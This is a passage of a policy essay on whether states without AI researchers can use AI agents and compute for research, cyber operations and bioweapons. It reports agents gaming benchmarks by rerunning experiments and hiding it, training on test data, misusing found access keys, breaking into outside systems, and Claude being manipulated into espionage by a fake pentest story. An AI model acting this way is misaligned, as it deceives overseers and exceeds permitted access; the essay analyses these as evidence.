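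MBZUAI, the university behind K2 Horizon, has had more stable leadership. Eric Xing, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, became its president in 2021 and built up its work on large models. The university has also opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can employ people who do not want to live in Abu Dhabi. Researchers at a university can supervise students, publish papers and release their work openly, which they could not do in a secret military project. A few careers are too little evidence to tell how long foreign researchers usually stay in the UAE, or how many of them the K2 team could lose before its work suffered.

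A G42 executive told Semafor in May 2026 that the war with Iran was deterring skilled workers, but gave no numbers, so the effect may be small. If it lasts, the UAE could do more of its research at its offices in California and Paris. Its researchers there would be under American or French law, though, and competing employers could easily recruit them.

### What money buys in Silicon Valley

The American company xAI shows how fast a rich newcomer can build a team when the experts live nearby. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023 with co-founders from laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and it released its first model that November. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months. In July 2025, two years after the announcement, its Grok 4 model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index, a major ranking of AI models.

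xAI did not keep that position, and by early 2026 about half of its co-founders had left. Leicht notes that xAI now rents out compute to Anthropic, which suggests that xAI had more chips than it could use well.

Meta already had a large AI laboratory when it began a hiring campaign in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception. It invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive to run a new laboratory, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Several recruits left within weeks. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and clearly improved on Llama 4, but ranked behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

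Both companies got close to the frontier by spending money, which no Gulf state has done. But their recruits could change jobs without moving to another country, and many had worked together and already knew who was good. A Gulf government could match the salaries, but it would have to persuade people to move, and it would have fewer experts of its own to judge candidates.

### Choosing experts without being one

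A long list of publications or a famous employer is not a reliable guide to an AI researcher's skill. Hundreds of people may have worked on a leading model, and an outsider cannot easily tell who made the difficult decisions and who followed instructions. In the McAllister roundtable, Kampani describes the same problem in weapons programmes, where political leaders cannot judge their own experts' skill.

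Yugoslavia's experience suggests a way for a state to choose researchers without expertise at home. The Slovenian physicist Črtomir Zupančič joked that the regime should let any scientist go abroad, but employ him as a scientist on his return only if a respectable foreign institution had offered him a job. A government could seriously apply this rule to AI researchers. It would have to pay more, since everyone who passed the test would have another offer, and it would miss good researchers whom nobody had noticed yet.

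A state without its own researchers can hire one trustworthy expert to judge the rest. Robert Walen, a Dutch physicist, had this role at Yugoslavia's largest nuclear institute in the early 1950s. He blocked the return of a student who had received terrible grades in Belgium. Soon after Walen went back to France in 1954, the institute took the student in because the student had good political connections. The arrangement works only as long as the expert stays and the government listens, and the government still has to choose the first expert without help.

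A government can compare a finished model with free ones, but it faces harder decisions earlier, when the team asks for another six months or twice as many chips. It can ask an independent specialist for a second opinion, as Perón eventually did, but if the project is secret, it must first tell another outsider about it.

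## Using AI in place of missing researchers

A government that runs an AI model on its own machines can get a second opinion without telling any outsider, and can give the model some of the work that it has nobody else to do. The model can explain a published training method, write the code for it, run the experiment and suggest why it failed. No earlier purchase made up for its buyer's inexperience in this way. Libya's technicians, for example, could not learn how to balance a rotor from the centrifuge itself.

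Some tacit knowledge may come with the model. The bomb designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed took their judgement with them when they retired. But AI developers train models partly by having them practise on programming and other problems and grading their attempts, and the resulting skill stays in the weights.

If AI can do researchers' work well enough, a state could use part of its compute to run AI and ease its shortage of researchers. It would then matter less how poorly raw compute substitutes for researchers.

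### What agents do at AI companies

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs, read the results and continue working, sometimes for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

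OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues on other teams for help with many technical problems, and some of those colleagues held office hours. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined. OpenAI attributes this, partly on anecdotal evidence, to agents being very good at this kind of troubleshooting. A new team in a country with few experienced engineers has few people to ask, so troubleshooting may be the most useful help an agent can give it. However, OpenAI's agents were fixing systems that experienced people had built.

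In a November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. This pattern would suit an inexperienced buyer fairly well. A good monitor should catch problems like the one in K2 Horizon's training, where the software reloaded the same faulty copy more than forty times, and a buyer can get serving code free from projects such as vLLM.

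The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. At $2,400 per person per day, AI for a team of 50 would cost about $30 million a year, which a rich state could easily afford.

The 46% doesn't mean agents can do 46% of a researcher's job. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they have little reason to choose ones they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI's September success rates also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

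Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. By the end of November, The News International reported, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in recent gains.

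METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on the main index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated rate falls to 1.4 times the earlier one when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

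Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have many excellent researchers. If agents mainly make good researchers faster, they will help these companies more than they help a state with few, and the state could fall further behind while using the same tools. Agents can replace missing researchers only if they work well for people who could not do the research themselves.

METR has piloted an experiment that could be adapted to test how well AI makes up for missing research expertise. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. (Fine-tuning is a common form of post-training.) METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the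 models, but repeating it with novices and experienced researchers using the same model would show how much expertise still matters on this task.

### Agents that train models alone

*PostTrainBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts an AI agent closer to the position of a buyer without researchers. The agent gets a raw model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and one H100 chip for ten hours, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It must find or write the training examples, choose a method and run it. The final score combines results for four small models on seven tests.

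*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results under the same rules. The table leaves out competition mathematics, where neither agent's models reached 11%.

| Test | Before training (%) | Trained by Opus 4.8 (%) | Trained by Grok 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| Short programming problems | 12.8 | 47.3 | 51.3 |
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Open-ended requests | 1.3 | 36.1 | 14.1 |
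| Health advice | 9.5 | 31.7 | 11.3 |
| Advanced science questions | 8.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted average, all seven tests | 7.5 | 32.9 | 23.5 |

The models' own developers, who had skilled staff and far more than ten hours, reached an average of 51.1% with their official versions. Opus 4.8, working alone, achieved about 58% of the developers' improvement. Some of that improvement is easy to achieve. The science test offers four answers to each question, so a score of 28% is barely better than guessing, and much of the improvement probably came from teaching the models to answer in the required form.

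Agents can beat professionals on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an older OpenAI model, trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The agent had to train for only one test, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many things. A security service that wants a model to sort one kind of document would have a similarly narrow target.

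Open models can do this work too. TrainExplorer is a system that separates planning a training strategy from carrying it out, and its developers tested it with GLM-5.2, which a state can run on its own chips. *TrainExplorer* also describes a rival system, AutoTrainess, that builds human training expertise into the software the agent uses. If developers publish more such systems, a buyer could download some of the know-how it would otherwise have to hire. Earlier open models had trouble with longer projects. *InnovatorBench* tested two of them, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, alongside Claude 4 and GPT-5, all from 2025, and found that the agents were impatient, managed computing resources poorly and relied too much on standard templates.

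METR (2026) warned in July that benchmarks of AI research often use problems unlike those at the frontier, and that most either have no human result for comparison or have only one from a person who worked for eight or forty hours. The models used in PostTrainBench are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so a good result there is weak evidence that an agent could manage a large training run.

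### Inventing a method

Agents did much worse when they had to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on a recent paper about SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a method that gave a similar improvement.

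By a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from rerunning the same experiment, the figure was 15%. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5 found no improvement.

Epoch AI then tested models that did know about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when given the full text of the paper. Soviet physicists had a similar problem with Klaus Fuchs's papers, although they eventually built a working bomb.

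A state that only wants to copy established methods does not need to invent new ones. The agents' failures when given the paper matter more to such a state, because they suggest that agents still have trouble carrying out a new method that someone else has already explained.

### Who notices when the agent is wrong?

Both agents in Epoch AI's test inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. The purpose recorded in Fable 5's logs was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Fable 5's final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's did not mention them. The researchers discovered them by reading the logs, and concluded that a person would have to check all such work carefully.

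Agents also cheated on PostTrainBench. The *PostTrainBench* abstract reports that they trained on the test questions, downloaded finished models instead of training their own, and used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The benchmark's designers use another AI model to look for cheating and give an agent no credit when that model finds any. A state could do the same, but someone has to decide what counts as cheating and check whether the model detects it reliably.

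This checking lets a buyer make good use of even a mediocre agent, whereas a buyer who cannot recognise failures may be misled by a fairly good one. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one correctly. If someone recognises every failure and tells the agent to try again, the project takes about 22 attempts on average (10 ÷ 0.46). If nobody recognises failures, the chance that all ten results are right is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. Even with a success rate of 79% per task, that chance is only about 9%. The example is simplified, since in real projects some programs fail visibly and an agent may fail the same task every time.

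Extra chips can make the problem worse. The 35,000 chips that the United States authorised for G42 and Humain could, if they did nothing else, run about 280 experiments of Epoch AI's size every day. If each experiment tested a method that doesn't work, and chance typically moved each score by one percentage point, the best method would still seem to add nearly three points. A method that really adds two points could easily go unnoticed, and an official who wants good news could report a chance result as a breakthrough every day.

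A disciplined buyer can avoid much of this without deep expertise by keeping a set of test questions hidden from the agents and repeating the most promising experiments to see whether the gains persist. Both precautions mostly use compute, which the buyer has, but they don't show whether the test measures anything useful. Judging that takes someone who knows the subject, such as an intelligence analyst for a model that sorts messages or a radar operator for one that processes radar signals. A state may have plenty of these people.

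It is harder to judge a plan for a large training run before paying for it. A ruler who relies on AI agents' reports could be misled for as long as Saddam Hussein was by his scientists, although the agents at least leave records that an independent expert can read.

Unsupervised agents can also damage the buyer's own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the same month OpenAI disclosed that several models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The models had been running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. These incidents happened at a company with a large security staff, and a ministry with none might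 not discover similar ones until much later.

### How soon agents could work without experts

Some forecasters expect this need for supervision to disappear soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's findings put the world on a path to AI systems that improve their successors with little human help. He cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which the company's model, Claude, leads its research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. If these forecasts are right, a state's lack of researchers would matter much less, provided it could obtain such a model.

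In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability. A state whose officials cannot judge research would need to change its organisations more than OpenAI would.

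A forecasting model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this disagreement matters. It divides research judgement into two skills. The first is predicting which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, which a developer can check by running the larger experiment. The second is knowing whether a better score means the AI is better in real use, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both skills equally fast, the model predicts that it will outperform top experts in June 2027. If AI improves only a sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029. Neither date is reliable, but one assumption about hard-to-check work shifts the forecast by 20 months, which is a good reason not to rely on the earlier date.

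Recent progress supports the optimists on checkable tasks. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's agents fell far short on open-ended research in October, though Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. I think Kapoor and his co-authors describe the present more accurately, but a government planning for 2028 should not assume that this shortfall will last.

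### The June 2026 directive

The best agents run on closed models, so using them requires permission from the company that hosts them and from its government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it switched off Fable 5 and its companion Mythos 5 worldwide, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The American government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Several accounts called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

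Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the order did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government knew of a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop the release of new frontier models. LBC reported that Amazon, which also hosts Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the two disabled models for "all users in all regions". Customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

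The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a state could not have avoided it by stationing its engineers in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost service without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that these customers' contracts gave them no remedy.

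Access has since returned, at least partly. By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm's notice that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. On 9 November Anthropic put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general release. Mythos 5.2, its counterpart with fewer safeguards, is open only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply. The interruption was temporary for many customers, but the United States has shown that it can stop a foreign research programme's agents in an evening. A friendly government such as the UAE's might soon be on a list of trusted partners, but a hostile one probably would not.

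### Rented agents and downloaded ones

A hosted research agent needs access to the project's code, data and failed experiments, so its provider could learn much more about the project than it would from occasional questions to a chatbot. If the provider noticed that a state was developing hacking tools or a surveillance system, it might cut off access, and the state would immediately lose the agents it was using in place of researchers.

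Agents that run on downloaded weights avoid these problems, but they are some months behind the best agents, and the state has to split its chips between running them and running their experiments.

METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how much the lag between open and closed models might slow a state's research. In the pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That interval is close to the smallest lag the British AI Security Institute found between open and closed models. If the difference in speed were similar for other research tasks, a state using open agents could make up for much of it by taking longer, as long as it was not trying to match the frontier. An open model too weak to detect its own mistakes would be a more serious handicap, because extra time would not help.

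A sensible buyer would use both. It could give hosted agents ordinary work, such as improving a model's Arabic or fixing a data centre's software, and keep an open model for secret projects. If its engineers did some of the work themselves, they would also learn from the hosted agents, and they would keep that knowledge even if they lost access to the agents. Montgomery's warning that imported technology can keep a buyer from developing its own skill also applies to a team that lets agents do everything.

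### When compute buys research labour

A state can already use the compute it buys to run AI systems that do useful research work, provided the results can be scored reliably and a failed attempt uses few resources. Adapting a small model to a narrow task meets both conditions. A state with good engineers, subject experts and an open model could probably make progress on such a task with few or no AI researchers, though many attempts would fail. Models adapted this way are good enough for some surveillance and military uses.

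For a large training run or a new method, the state also needs people who can choose the goal, notice a misleading result and stop the work, though it may need far fewer of them than before. A specialist who would once have spent most of the day writing code could now spend it checking what AI agents produce, so a government that can attract ten good people should get more from them than it would have a few years ago. The government still has to listen when they say an impressive result is false.

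A state that wants to automate AI research itself has the hardest task, because it needs agents near the frontier, a great deal of compute, and judgement about open-ended work that today's agents lack. If future agents acquire that judgement and somebody publishes their weights, a state with enough chips could use them as its research staff. It would probably still be behind the companies that built the agents, which would have been using them for months and on more chips. But it might develop dangerous capabilities that its own people could never have developed.

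## Turning a capable model into an attack or a weapon

A state with a capable model on its own machines can still fail to do any harm with it. To turn the model into an attack or a weapon, the state needs hackers, biologists, soldiers or police officers, and it may have plenty of them even if it has no AI researchers. The model can also do some of their work, though how much it can do and how serious its mistakes are depend on the use.

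### What a cyber force needs besides hackers

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but far fewer are active in cyber conflict. Nakayama (2023) gives five examples of active states, including Iran and North Korea, in *No shortcuts*, a review of a book by Max Smeets of ETH Zurich. Smeets tries to explain the gap in his book.

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) lists five things a cyber force needs: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of a software flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first. Besides hackers, he says, a cyber command needs analysts who know the target's country and language, strategists who can say what an attack should achieve, staff to open accounts and buy equipment, and, in many states, lawyers.

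Attackers often get in through a known flaw that nobody has repaired yet, so they depend less than people often think on zero-days, the flaws unknown to the software's maker that most worry governments and journalists. In December 2016 Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine with the help of a known flaw in a substation's protective equipment. Makers of industrial control systems take about 150 days on average to repair a flaw, and their customers may take much longer to install the repair. An attacker who knows the target well can do a lot in that time.

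Testing is harder to skimp on, especially for an attack meant to break machinery. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets describes how the United States and Israel prepared Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges. They mapped the Iranian plant, rebuilt part of it and tested the code on centrifuges that had belonged to Gaddafi's Libya, which never got them to enrich uranium for a bomb. This took nuclear scientists as well as programmers.

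A cyber command can also lack practice. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, require a parliamentary mandate before their cyber commands may attack. Smeets asks how a force that cannot operate in peacetime, even to spy, can recruit good people, train them and keep them. He warns in *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* that allies won't make up for what new cyber commands lack, so they will have to rely on themselves. The UAE's hired hackers and rented spyware show that money can overcome some of these problems.

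Smeets's argument works best for sabotage by armed forces. A state may also be saving a capability for a war, so the small number of active states doesn't prove that the others can't attack. He published his book in 2022, when no AI model could carry out any substantial part of an intrusion.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

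The hackers had written software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told the model that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude scouted the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

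People chose the targets and made the important decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. Even if Claude worked for only one hour and the review took ten minutes, one person could keep about six sequences going at once.

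The operators also had to check the results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A buyer without researchers has the same problem when an AI agent reports a successful experiment, except that a false research result is much harder to expose than a false password, which somebody can just try.

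The campaign shows that a few people can now do the work of a large team, but it does not show that beginners could do it. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Most of the group's tools were free and public, so its main technical contribution was the software that connected them to the model. Writing that software required knowing how an intrusion works.

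### How much skill do the attackers still need?

Later evidence suggests attackers need less skill than they used to. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account holder a risk score based on who the person seemed to be, how much the model had contributed and how much damage was possible. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score and so explained about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

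The score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether its owner's attacks worked, so it can't show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones. Most of the 832 used Claude to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The Chinese espionage group used a similar range of techniques to dozens of medium-risk accounts, but stood out because of the software it had built around the model.

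Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that publicly available programs now reproduce much of it. One team in the Chinese city of Changsha targeted about 50 organisations and found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates, but one of them had already interned at a security company, so even this team was not made up of novices. Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often amateurs fail.

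Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of an attack on a simulated company network, after making almost no progress eighteen months earlier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier, but none completed the whole attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once. Their activity was also noisy, which makes it fairly easy to detect.

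An AISI study of seven models found the same rate of improvement. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in August 2024, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A rich buyer can therefore use compute to make up for some missing expertise here.

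The NCSC's findings went out of date within weeks. Its assessment of the period to 2027 had correctly warned that "technical surprise is likely". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The open model Kimi K3 has since completed the company network too, though much less reliably.

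However, UK AISI and CAISI note that nobody was defending that network and that its designers had deliberately included a route to the target. A real attacker has to stay hidden, and AI can now do part of this work too. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until the products could not detect it. But this group already had plenty of experience.

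A state with a good open model and a few competent security engineers could probably spy on weakly defended organisations abroad, even if it had never had a cyber force. It would still have to choose targets, recognise false results and use what it stole. An attack like Stuxnet would require much more, because the attacker has to work out how a particular secret plant operates without being able to practise on it. No published test has measured whether a model can do this.

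### North Korea's hackers

North Korea has skilled hackers but very few advanced chips, the opposite of the Gulf states' problem. Its hackers wrecked computers at the film company Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. The government picks out gifted pupils, trains them for years and sends some to work abroad.

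These hackers also get the practice that Smeets thinks many cyber commands lack. They steal constantly, even in peacetime, and the regime needs the money, so it can easily tell whether an operation has worked. The Bangladesh theft and the attack on Sony came before today's AI models and required hardly any computing power.

North Korea's record proves that hackers can do serious damage without AI chips. It also suggests that chips are easier to add than hackers, though it doesn't prove that chips are useless without them. Sanctions stop North Korea from buying AI chips openly, but two servers are enough to run Kimi K3, and a state that smuggles on North Korea's scale could probably get them. A rich state with no hackers would need years to train its own or would have to hire foreigners. The same free model should therefore be more useful to North Korea, at least at first, because its hackers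 can tell a working exploit from one the model made up.

AI may also help North Korea make up for its shortage of skilled workers. The government earns money by placing workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers used Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs, and that they apparently could not write basic code or professional English without it. If so, the programme now depends less on how many people the regime can train.

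### Why biological weapons programmes disappointed

Hackers can retry an exploit within seconds, while biologists may wait days or weeks to learn that an experiment has failed, and may still not know why. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that developing bioweapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and that how a programme is organised determines whether its staff can pass that knowledge on.

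The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. It produced weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it achieved much less than its size and budget would suggest. Secrecy kept teams apart. According to Anthropic, most researchers at Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. People who don't know what their work is for cannot easily warn colleagues about relevant problems. A new plant in Kazakhstan had the documents for an anthrax weapon developed at older sites, but it still needed years of work and experienced staff from those sites to reproduce the weapon.

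Iraq did better with biological weapons than with nuclear ones, but its results were still poor. By 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The agents were crude, and the warheads would probably have destroyed much of the agent they carried.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but those attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. Its anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, though far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

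Three disappointing programmes cannot show that organisation was the cause each time. The Soviet Union also wanted weapons reliable enough for a major war, and a weapon that fell short of that standard could still kill many civilians. The cases still matter for AI because more written information would not obviously have solved the programmes' problems. All three had scientific literature and trained people, and Iraq and the Soviet Union also had state budgets.

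### Novices with an AI model

Researchers have since tested directly whether AI models help people who have no training in biology. The results depend on whether the participants worked on paper or in a laboratory.

AI helped novices a great deal on biology tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and design problems related to biosecurity. Some could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat experts without it.

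The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten novices answered the written questions, each switching between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer computer tasks. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

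UK AISI got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

The largest public trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the making of a virus. They were trained only in safety and how to use AI. The researchers randomly chose who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with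 the companies' safety filters off, and who had only the internet.

| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate, the difference would have been about five people. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes people less likely to succeed, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the main result,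 so it deserves less weight. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

The chat records help explain why AI helped less in the laboratory than on paper. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures such as growing cells. They often gave wrong answers when a task required them to choose particular genetic material, and participants could not tell that the answers were wrong. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show the hand movements. Over the weeks, participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while the other group became more confident that it would have helped.

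UK AISI thinks novices can do more. In its internal studies, some novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But UK AISI gives no numbers for these studies, and keen participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use of AI and success at growing cells.

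All these results come from models that are more than a year old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes and can comment on a photograph of an experiment. UK AISI found that models had begun to beat experts at this in mid-2025. Anthropic had been sure that its 2025 models would give little help with dangerous biological research, but said in September 2026 that it could no longer be sure of this for its latest models. The laboratory trial is good evidence that written answers overstated what novices could do in 2025, but it isn't good evidence that the same is true of a model released in late 2026.

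### A government can employ biologists

The trials measure how much AI helps an amateur working alone. A government does not need to rely on amateurs, because even a state with no AI researchers usually has trained staff in its universities, hospitals and veterinary laboratories. These staff can already do the routine work that most of the novices failed to do.

Trained biologists have less to gain from basic instruction, but they can make better use of a model's advice because they can spot a wrong answer before wasting a month on it. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of AI varied with biology experience, but 84% of their participants were in the lowest third of the experience scale. Zhang and colleagues tested experts, but didn't give them AI.

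Anthropic describes five cases from 2026 in which researchers got around its regional restrictions to use Claude for biology that could have both medical and military uses. Several of the researchers had state funding or worked with state laboratories. One reached Claude through a reseller and had it draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. Another spent weeks planning experiments with two of Anthropic's weaker models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant to do harm.

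These cases suggest that AI now saves trained scientists time on planning, analysis and paperwork. The weapons programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied struggled for other reasons: laboratory staff could not talk to each other, and managers did not understand the work. A model has no access to what a neighbouring team has learned but never written down. A government that wanted a biological weapon would still have to bring the right people together, keep them there for years and let them admit mistakes, while keeping the programme secret.

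### Why armed drones spread faster than expected

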